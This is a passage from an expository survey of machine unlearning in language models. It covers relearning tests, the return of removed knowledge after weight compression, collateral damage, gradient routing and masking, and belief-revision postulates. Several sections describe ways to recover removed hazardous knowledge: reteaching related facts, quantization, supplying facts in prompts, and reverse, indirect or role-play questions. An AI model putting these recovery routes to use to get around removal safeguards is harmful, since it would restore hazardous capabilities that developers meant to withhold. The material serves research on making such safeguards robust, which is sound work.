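Nobody can calculate how much of the removed information remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test that suits joint removal. They unlearn a group of facts together, teach the model some of them again, and check whether the others return. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. For example, the years of four historical events don't reveal the year of a fifth. If the model can give the fifth year after relearning the other four, it must have kept that information, and unlearning only made it harder to reach.

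The researchers used four collections of facts, each divided into five groups of 157 questions. Three covered things that Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. The fourth consisted of the birthdays of invented people, which they first had to teach the model. They tried to unlearn each collection with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training on wrong answers, then retaught the model four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They mainly considered unlearning runs that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent.

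Their main measure compares the unlearned model with the original one after both have gone through the reteaching:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught facts / original model's accuracy on the same facts

For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 65 percent and the unlearned one 57, the recovery rate would be 88 percent. Measured from the guessing level of 25 percent, it would be 32 of 40 points, or 80 percent, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, accuracy on the untaught dates was still high after reteaching.

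For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the other two methods stayed below 35 percent. That is close to the result for a model that had never learned the birthdays, which scored at most 31.2 percent after the same reteaching. Facts that a model has only recently learned seem easier to remove, which is a reason to be careful with experiments on invented facts, such as Wu and colleagues' test of deep unlearning.

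A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, reteaching some might not bring back the others. To see whether the test could detect more selective hiding, they built a model that concealed certain birthdays but gave others from the same collection. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays rose from 35 to 83 percent, so the test detected the hiding in this artificial case.

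The need for independent facts is a more serious limit for deep unlearning. If a developer retaught the model who Ron's and Ginny's parents are, the model could infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so the return of that target would not show whether the weights had kept it. One solution would be to keep each target in the same group as its supporting facts, then reteach facts about other families and test the model on the Weasleys. Skills are harder to divide. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where it is difficult to find parts that don't help with one another.

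Newer methods do much better on this kind of test. Sondej and colleagues unlearned 189 biology facts in Llama-3.1-8B, retaught 94 of them, and tested the model on the other 95. The recovery rate, measured by the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, was 88 percent for NPO and 23 percent for RepSelect. They also tried an attack that exploited how RepSelect works, and it recovered less than ordinary reteaching.

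RepSelect removed more when the researchers let it change the model more. With the loosest limit they tried, its recovery rate fell to about 3 percent, but the model's MMLU score also fell, from 71.3 to 49.4 percent. The method's designers produced these results, and an outside team might find a weakness they missed.

### Does removal survive compression?

Before putting a model to use, developers often compress it by storing each weight less precisely. This can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose compression rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning has moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.31. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed model is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

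In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that existing methods spread their changes thinly over billions of weights. A typical change was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in a common 4-bit format, which allows each weight only 16 levels. They tested six other methods and their own, MANSU, before and after compression. MANSU changes a small part of the network and enlarges each change until it is big enough to survive rounding. The table shows some of their results. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

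| Model and field | Method | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | NPO | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | MANSU | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 80.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, biology | MANSU | 80.3% | 61.7% | 58.1% |
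| Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity | SimNPO | 53.7% | 27.0% | 40.3% |

In the worst case, SimNPO on Qwen, compression restored half of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Sadhu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83 percent. They write that the forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method, but several of their scores stayed the same or fell after compression, and many of the increases were only a point or two, which is hard to distinguish from noise on a multiple-choice test.

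MANSU's scores did not rise after compression in any of the eight combinations of model and test in the main comparison. However, this result means less if the method removed little knowledge in the first place, and on Qwen the compressed model still answered 58.1 percent of the biology questions correctly. RepSelect's removal also survived compression in Sondej and colleagues' test, where the probability of the right biology answers was 2.0 percent before 4-bit compression and 1.9 percent after. Since results vary so much between methods and models, a developer should test the compressed version that people will use.

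Sadhu and colleagues also propose looking inside the network for signs that knowledge is still there. Their measure compares how much each connection in the relevant part of the network contributes to an answer before and after unlearning. A value near 0 means those connections work as before, and a value of about 1 or more means unlearning has largely disrupted them. A method that only redirects the model's output scored about 0.04 on biology, while MANSU scored 1.14. But a high value can come from general damage as well as careful removal. SimNPO scored 1.43 on the same model while lowering its MMLU score from 60.3 to 29.5 percent.

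### Harmless knowledge nearby

Tests of general knowledge can hide a severe loss in one subject because they average over so many. Li and colleagues found that scores in introductory virology, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, fell by almost 30 points after RMU. If all the subjects counted equally, that drop would lower the average by only about half a point.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used harmless Wikipedia text to measure how far such damage spreads. They made ten forget sets for each of ten subjects, with 50 passages in each set, and unlearned each set separately. They then tested the model on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about the other nine subjects. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent. Perplexity rises as a model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text.

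| Passages tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 4.97 times |
| Same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.49 times |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.31 times |

The damage was smaller further from the forget set, but accuracy on unrelated subjects still fell by about 3 points, nearly as much as on the same subject. That loss matters because far more of a model's knowledge lies outside any one subject than within it. The model also still correctly answered more than half of the questions about the passages it was supposed to forget, so the removal was less successful than the fivefold increase in perplexity suggests.

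NPO and a third method changed the model much less, raising perplexity on the forget set by 5 to 65 percent on average, and the damage followed the same order of distance. Some forget sets also did more harm than others under identical settings. With gradient ascent on Llama, the most damaging set did about twice as much harm as the least damaging.

A developer may be able to predict part of this harm before unlearning anything. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to estimate how much damage would spread from a forget set to another set of passages. The most useful predictors were relations between the two sets, such as their similarity in meaning, vocabulary and length. For Llama with gradient ascent, the best statistical model explained about 82 percent of the variation in damage on subjects left out of its training. On one further held-out subject, the models explained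 between 57 and 71 percent. A developer choosing between several minimal deep unlearning sets could use such estimates to decide which to try first, though the predictions would need checking on short lists of facts.

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for losses that the usual tests had missed. They took keywords from harmful texts in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, a harmful text that mentioned mixing two substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. The unlearned models gave replies of the lowest possible quality to 75.2 percent of these questions, although the original model could answer them. Many of the replies were incomplete or gibberish.

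For questions on more distant subjects, the figure was 98.7 percent. But Ko and colleagues had trained a program to find questions that an unlearned model would answer badly, and kept those with the worst replies, so nearly all of them were bound to fail. The result shows that such gaps exist well outside the forget set, but not how common they are.

The benchmark scores showed little sign of the gaps in harmless knowledge. For three of the four methods, this was because the researchers tested that knowledge on TruthfulQA, the same 817 questions they had used as the retain set. A model just trained on those questions will do well on them. Adding material on the newly discovered gaps to the retain set didn't fully solve the problem, because repairing them made it harder to keep the harmful material out, and new gaps appeared elsewhere.

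### Knowledge that comes back from outside

Even if the knowledge is gone from the weights, a user can supply it again in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants to stop a model from reasoning about tigers. After she removes the concept, the model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, and removing the last two would damage what it knows about zebras. A user can then describe a big striped cat, under any name, and the model can reason about it as before.

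This would work even with a model retrained from scratch without any documents about tigers, so better unlearning can't prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on requests and responses. Their paper presents no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer biology questions when given the right passage, which supports the argument. The tiger is an easy case, though, because a short description supplies everything the model is missing. A user can't supply the proportions of the secret loaf this way without already knowing them.

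A model may also work out a missing fact from hints. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No training example named Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The trained model could still often identify the city, its country and what people ate there.

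The models did this without writing out any reasoning, so a developer reading their output would not have seen the inference. They did worse when the researchers put the hints in the prompt instead of training on them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. None of these models had been through unlearning, so the results apply most directly to filtering. Deleting every document that states a fact may leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. The same problem could arise if a developer later trained an unlearned model on documents containing such hints.

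Removal can still be worthwhile if it makes misuse harder. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach, although they warn that developers have overestimated this kind of protection before. Anyone supplying a missing document must first know that it exists, find it and judge whether it is correct. The original model would have saved them that work. Neither Deeb and Roger nor Shumailov and colleagues measured how much this helps, which depends on how rare the knowledge is and how skilled the person is.

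Getting the removed information takes less extra effort if the model can search for documents itself. Xu and colleagues note that a system built around a model may keep the same information in search indexes, saved conversations and temporary copies, so testing the model alone can't show that the information is gone from the whole system. If the bakery's recipe is still in a folder that the model can search, removing it from the weights will not stop a customer from getting it. Xu and colleagues also recommend checking again after later updates.

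## Does a model store knowledge in items that can be removed separately?

Most removal methods start with a list of items, such as the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings or that the secret loaf contains rye. For each item, the developer looks for a change to the weights that removes it and little else. The list describes what the model can answer, but the weights may have no separate part for each item. Philosophers debated this in 1990, using a network with fewer than a hundred weights.

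### The argument from a small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from the way people ordinarily talk about belief. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. People also assume that one belief can affect what someone thinks or does while another has no effect. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have used either belief or both to reach this conclusion, and most people would say there is a fact about which he used.

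Ramsey and colleagues call the view behind these examples propositional modularity. On this view, each belief is a separate state with its own meaning. A person can gain or lose one belief without the others, and each belief helps to cause other beliefs and actions. Many older computer models of memory worked this way. They gave each proposition its own labelled node, so a programmer could delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

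Ramsey and colleagues' Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with about 70 adjustable numbers. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have fins" began with the same eight digits. Ten of the 16 propositions were true and six, such as "Fish have legs", were false. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

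All 16 propositions passed through the same four hidden units, so each answer depended on many weights that also contributed to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represented any single proposition, and that it made no sense to ask whether the record of "Dogs have fur" had helped produce a particular answer.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". An older model of memory would have stored the addition as one new node. But the differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and none corresponded to the added proposition.

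This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of training Network A on one more proposition. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same propositions would probably also differ in many of their weights. A better test would start with Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the new proposition without disturbing the old ones, which is roughly what editing methods now do.

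Network A also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", although neither was in its training set. It therefore had no stored item for "Cats have legs" that a developer could take out. The developer would have to change whatever led the network to treat cats like dogs, and its answers about cats' fur and paws might depend on that too.

Ramsey and colleagues were mainly interested in people. They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, turned out not to exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way.

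### Could the items be there in some other form?

Some critics replied that the separate items might exist but be hard to see. For example, a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that a casual inspection would miss it, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics needed to give some reason to expect one.

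Other critics looked for the items in the network's activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on one set of values, and a different proposition produces a different set. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns last only while the network processes the proposition, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when asleep.

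One could then say that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last but argued that they aren't separate, because the same weights support all of them. If Clouseau's memory were such a network, nobody could say that his disposition about the hotel had been active while the one about the train had not.

If each fact has its own pattern of activity, a developer might be able to detect when the model is using a fact and block the answer. But she still would not have a separate set of weights to delete for that fact.

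Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that a network that spreads its knowledge across its weights has no separate part for each proposition, but argues that a proposition can still have effects of its own. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single cause although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which someone can add or delete a single item even though each item is spread across the weights. If Egan is right, a developer can't conclude from distributed storage alone that separate removal is impossible, and has to test it on the network in question.

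Egan also doubts that people lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Deep unlearning addresses the same problem, which would remain even if a model stored each fact in a separate set of weights.

A more radical reply is that everyday talk about belief doesn't commit us to any view of how the mind is built. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, points out that we can say David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that the same thing is in all their heads. He argues that if propositional modularity requires only that some mechanism produces beliefs, a distributed network can satisfy it. If it requires the mechanism itself to consist of sentence-like parts, he says, ordinary talk about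 belief doesn't commit anyone to it.

Egan and Bogdan make a good case that a distributed network could have beliefs. Even if they are right, a safety team still needs to know whether it can remove one belief without disturbing the others.

### What researchers have found inside language models

The best-known attempt to find where a model stores a fact is causal tracing. Researchers disrupt the model's processing of a subject's name, then restore parts of its internal activity to see which ones bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), along with the editing method ROME, and used it again for MEMIT. Apart from the last layers, where the model is about to produce the answer, restoring activity in the middle layers usually had the largest effect.

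*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reviews this method and describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model may advise a tourist to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The method also seems to pick out words more than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

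Tracing identifies layers that help the model recall facts. But a single layer helps recall many facts, and tracing measures the layer's activity rather than its weights, so it doesn't identify weights that serve only one fact.

Researchers have often tried to confirm where a model stores a fact by changing the model at that location and checking that its answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that this check doesn't establish that edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that no other location would work better. The paper's main finding is that where tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing works best. An edit in one layer may override information that is still present in another, much as closing a valve anywhere along a pipe stops a tap even though the water is stored elsewhere. A successful edit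 is therefore weak evidence of removal.

Research on a model's activity gives more support to the idea of separate items. Chalmers discusses, for example, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained to play the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from its activity which squares held black and white tiles. When they altered the activity so that one square appeared to hold a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. In effect, they had changed a single item of information, though only while that activity lasted.

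In large language models, researchers look for features, which are directions in a layer's activity that correspond to something recognisable. Chalmers describes how Templeton and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that represent the model's activity with far more units, only a few of which are active at once. The largest had 34 million units, about 100 of them active at a time. Just under half of its units seemed to have an intelligible meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude keep bringing up the bridge.

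This suggests that a model can represent a concept fairly separately, but that its features still overlap. According to Chalmers, the activity in the layer consists of somewhat over 10,000 numbers per token. A space with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, so millions of features can't all fit that way. Changing the activity along one direction must therefore affect some of the others, as it did with the bakery's loaf and roll. The Golden Gate unit also responded to other bridges.

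A feature for a concept also differs from a stored fact. Chalmers rules out the idea that a model has a unit for every proposition, and thinks it more plausible that models combine concepts. He cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who decoded names and countries from a model's activity and then used another probe to determine which belonged together, such as Greg and Italy in "Greg lives in Italy". If models build propositions this way, deleting the feature for Italy would damage far more than the fact about Greg.

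In later unlearning experiments by Sondej and colleagues, the changes that would unlearn the capitals of France and Spain overlapped heavily. RepSelect still removed biology facts with little other damage by avoiding the directions that such changes share. Those models therefore seem to store facts in weights that overlap heavily but not completely. A developer can target the part specific to a group of facts, but may have to leave some of the shared part in place.

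In Deeb and Roger's relearning test, reteaching a model some facts brought back others that were logically independent of them. The model may therefore retrieve separate facts through a shared mechanism, and changing that mechanism is often easier than changing the facts.

### Describing a model by propositions it doesn't store

Chalmers proposes a middle position between saying that a model has a store of separate beliefs and saying that it has none. People usually understand beliefs and desires as states of a mind, and it is controversial whether AI systems have minds. He therefore suggests speaking of generalized propositional attitudes, which include any state in which a system represents the world as being a certain way or aims to make it so. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings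 also counts, because it can be accurate or inaccurate even though it contains nothing like a sentence.

On this proposal, a system doesn't need an internal language or a separate sentence for each thing it represents. For example, a road map with Paris at the top, Lyon below it and Marseille at the bottom represents Lyon as south of Paris, Marseille as south of Lyon, and many other distances and directions. A reader can state each of these facts separately, but no mark on the map represents only one of them. To remove the fact that Lyon is south of Paris, the mapmaker has to move or erase a town, which also changes other facts the map shows.

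Chalmers notes that a complete list of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes "it is raining or it is Tuesday" and endless similar statements. Models also answer some questions differently depending on the wording. He compares these cases to people who are in between believing and not believing something.

Chalmers defends explaining a model's behaviour in terms of propositions, even if a complete account of its calculations could explain it without mentioning them. He argues that people would find such an account very hard to follow, and that it would miss useful generalisations. This seems right for a safety team, which has to state what it wants removed in terms that people can understand and test. His proposal gives the team good reason to write its forget set as a list of propositions, but the team would still need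 experiments to find out whether each one can be removed from the weights separately.

### Training a model so that a part can be deleted

If ordinary training doesn't keep hazardous knowledge separate, the developer may be able to force the model to store it separately. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. With gradient routing, the developer chooses a region of the network and labels the unwanted text. When the model trains on labelled text, the program blocks some or all of the gradient outside that region, so what the model learns from the text collects inside it. After training, the developer deletes the region.

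An experiment with handwritten digits shows why it might be necessary to control where a network stores knowledge. A network trained to compress and reproduce only half of the digits could also reproduce the others quite accurately, because different digits have a lot in common. Cloud and colleagues then trained a network on all ten, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder that received only the second half could reproduce 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

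In their first test of removing knowledge from a language model, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories. The unwanted stories were the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added neurons to the model, routed the forest stories to them, and deleted those neurons after training. When every forest story had a label, leaving those stories out of training gave the removal that best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, routing did better than leaving out the labelled stories, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so when they routed more text.

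Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories produces neurons in the chosen region that help predict text about forests. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so the model already predicts much of it correctly. This leaves less error for training to correct, so the rest of the network learns less about forests. A rival method with two separate modules failed unless every label was present, because it switched off the forest module for unlabelled stories and the other module learned about forests from them.

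Absorption lets routing work when some labels are missing, but it also makes the separation less precise. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activity. The words most closely aligned with that number then included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well as California. Such grouping suits a developer who wants to remove a whole field, but not one who wants to remove a single fact.

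In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion weights, the researchers separated knowledge of virology from other knowledge, but far from completely. They routed 20 words connected with virology to a small region of the model and then deleted that region. At first, the loss, which rises as a model predicts text less well, went up by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short period of training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After the researchers had also retrained the model on two of the biology papers, its loss on such papers was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 on web text. The biology figure was 0.17 when they left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

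### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published a revised method, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The method sets aside, in each layer, a few units and attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another) for the unwanted knowledge. The program then processes text differently depending on its label.

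| Text | Weights used in predicting it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the part set aside |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the part set aside | All except the part set aside |
| No confident label | All | All |

Let g₁ be the gradient for the weights set aside and g₂ the gradient for the other weights. Training on an unwanted passage updates the model using (g₁, 0) instead of (g₁, g₂), so the other weights don't change. The earlier version of the method blocked the gradient as it passed through the model's activations. Shilov and colleagues say that this distorts what the other weights learn and still lets some of the unwanted information reach them. They also switch off the set-aside weights when training on harmless text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

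They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled to see what would happen when a classifier missed unwanted text. With a fifth of it unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight in the model. After the researchers deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

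leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

If a developer filters the data, leakage is 1 by definition, because the whole model learns from everything the filter misses. With masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 in the 64-million-weight model, even when up to 40 percent of the Spanish data had no label. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Masking left the model worse at English than filtering the data did. When 1 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80 percent of the way through training.

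Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. They removed the masks from a model they had trained with perfect labels and measured how strongly new text would change each part. Spanish text mainly changed the weights set aside for it, and English text mainly changed the others. Unlabelled text therefore tended to reinforce the separation once it existed.

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The researchers aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article one main topic, so biology inside an article about medicine could go unlabelled. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse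 at biology than both of these models. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, it was better than the model trained without all four subjects and worse than the one trained without biology alone. Masking needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance as an unfiltered model.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything. This took 13 million biology tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after the narrower filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking.

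The largest of these models has only 0.7 billion weights, while most of the unlearning experiments described earlier used models with 7 or 8 billion. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, so they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer hazardous questions. The encouraging trend in leakage also comes only from the test with Spanish. English and Spanish are probably easier to separate than harmless and hazardous biology because they use largely different words.

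Both methods require the developer to decide before training which knowledge might need to be removed, so neither helps with a model that already exists. But one training run produces both a complete model for approved researchers and a version without the region for everyone else.

Each of these language-model tests set aside one region for one subject. A developer who wanted the option of removing biology or chemistry separately would need a region for each, and would have to decide where to put the knowledge they share. Deleting biology would damage chemistry if the shared knowledge were in the biology region, but if it were in the general part of the model, it would remain even after she deleted both subjects.

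## Which rules of belief change hold for a neural network?

The postulates of AGM theory relate a reasoner's beliefs before and after she gives one up. They don't depend on how she stores her beliefs, so a researcher can test the postulates by questioning a model, even if its weights contain no separate item for each fact. K stands for the answers the model reliably gives before A is removed, and K ÷ A for those it gives afterwards. Few researchers have set out to test the postulates this way, but many existing experiments are relevant to them.

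### Closure

Closure requires a reasoner to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Researchers have mostly tested this in language models by changing one fact and checking whether the facts that depend on it also change, which they call ripple effects. For example, a model edited to say that Napoleon was born in Lyon should stop saying that he was born on an island. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues (2023) and Cohen and colleagues (2024) had found that edited models often get such consequences wrong.

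Hase and colleagues wanted to measure the failure exactly, so they built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They took people, places and properties from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied, for instance, affected their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the 100,000 facts.

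They compared the model with a Bayesian reasoner, a program that updates its confidence by the rules of probability. It works by counting sentences. If N sentences say where a person studied, n of them name a particular school, and there are V possible schools, its confidence in that school is

p(school) = (1 + n) / (V + N)

An edit counts as many extra sentences, such as 1,000, that all name the new school. The reasoner then works out the person's probable occupation by considering every school:

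p(job) = sum over schools of p(job | school) × p(school)

Suppose that after an edit, a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a person having graduated from an architecture school and 0.05 to a music school. If 60 percent of the first school's graduates and 2 percent of the second's become architects, the model's confidence that the person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.57.

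In 5,000 test cases, the edited model always gave the new answer to the question it had been trained on. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right new answer only 1 percent of the time. It had presumably memorised each person's job as a separate fact, so changing the school left the job unchanged. It also failed at simple logic. After one edit, it gave a high probability to a sentence about where someone had studied, but not to the same sentence followed by "is true".

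Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method, on a tiny model that never properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and they replaced facts instead of removing them. Newer models can do better if they have time to reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without "thinking" before answering. In models built for it, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't otherwise recall reliably. It also produced up to a fifth of the facts that the model showed no sign of having stored, perhaps by inference from others. The study didn't involve unlearning, but it suggests that a removal tested only on quick answers may fail when the model reasons for longer.

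Models can break closure, meaning they can fail to draw conclusions that follow from the facts they hold, so a tester can't rely on them to draw the ones that would expose a failed removal. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their rules about family relationships directly to the remaining facts.

Even a perfect reasoner would show some failures of closure if believing a statement means being confident enough in it. Almeida and Casals suggest counting a statement as a belief when its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. Two independent facts with probabilities of 0.92 would each qualify, but their conjunction would not, because its probability is only about 0.85.

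### Extensionality and the reversal curse

Extensionality requires that giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences have the same result. Language models have trouble treating equivalent sentences alike even before any knowledge is removed. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to use the fact as "B is A".

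*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test that used invented celebrities. One training sentence said that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and sentences about her always put her name first. Models trained this way could not generalise to the reversed statement. Swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always produce an equivalent one, however. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question must use the proper inverse relation, such as "was directed by" for "directed".

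Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, and proposed training on every text both forwards and backwards. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training the model to fill in hidden words. Models given ordinary training answered almost no reversed questions correctly. Two versions of hidden-word training raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 86 and 45 percent, but accuracy fell to zero if the celebrity's name was never among the hidden words.

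The model's activity for a fact also remained far from its activity for the reversed fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore think the model stores the two directions as separate entries, although their analysis could have missed a complicated connection between the two. If they are right, a developer has to remove two entries for each fact.

Models now have much less trouble recalling well-documented facts in reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Letting it think before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that models store both directions but have trouble recalling one. I find this less conclusive than they do, because a model given "Oasis"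 as an option can recall where Oasis first played, which requires only the original direction.

Removal can again leave a model revealing a fact under some wordings of a question but not others. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. Direct questions name the disaster and ask for a fact about it. Reverse questions give the fact and ask which event it belongs to. Indirect questions identify the disaster only through clues, such as its date. A fact counts as forgotten only if no wording of the question reveals it. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still revealed.

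| Method | Forget set | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | Direct questions | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| RMU | Direct and reverse | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| NPO | Direct questions | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| NPO | Direct and reverse | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | Direct questions | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | Direct and reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JensUn++, the team's own method, trains the model to give a fixed refusal. Putting both directions in the forget set solved the reversal problem for NPO but hardly helped RMU. The larger forget set also came with a more varied retain set, so the reverse questions may not explain all of the improvement. The indirect questions describe the same fact in other terms, so successful unlearning on them doesn't show that a model has lost separate supporting facts.

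Whether removal affects an answer can depend on a single capital letter. After training on direct questions, RMU disrupted answers to any question containing "Challenger" but not lowercase "challenger". Models seem much less sensitive to wording before removal. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, so the removal probably causes the sensitivity.

Translation caused less trouble. Peleg and colleagues also tried asking questions in French and Spanish, role-playing, and other tricks. In their main tests, which removed 100 facts about four topics, these questions revealed at most two more facts with any removal method. This result is encouraging, but the models were small, with 3 to 9 billion weights.

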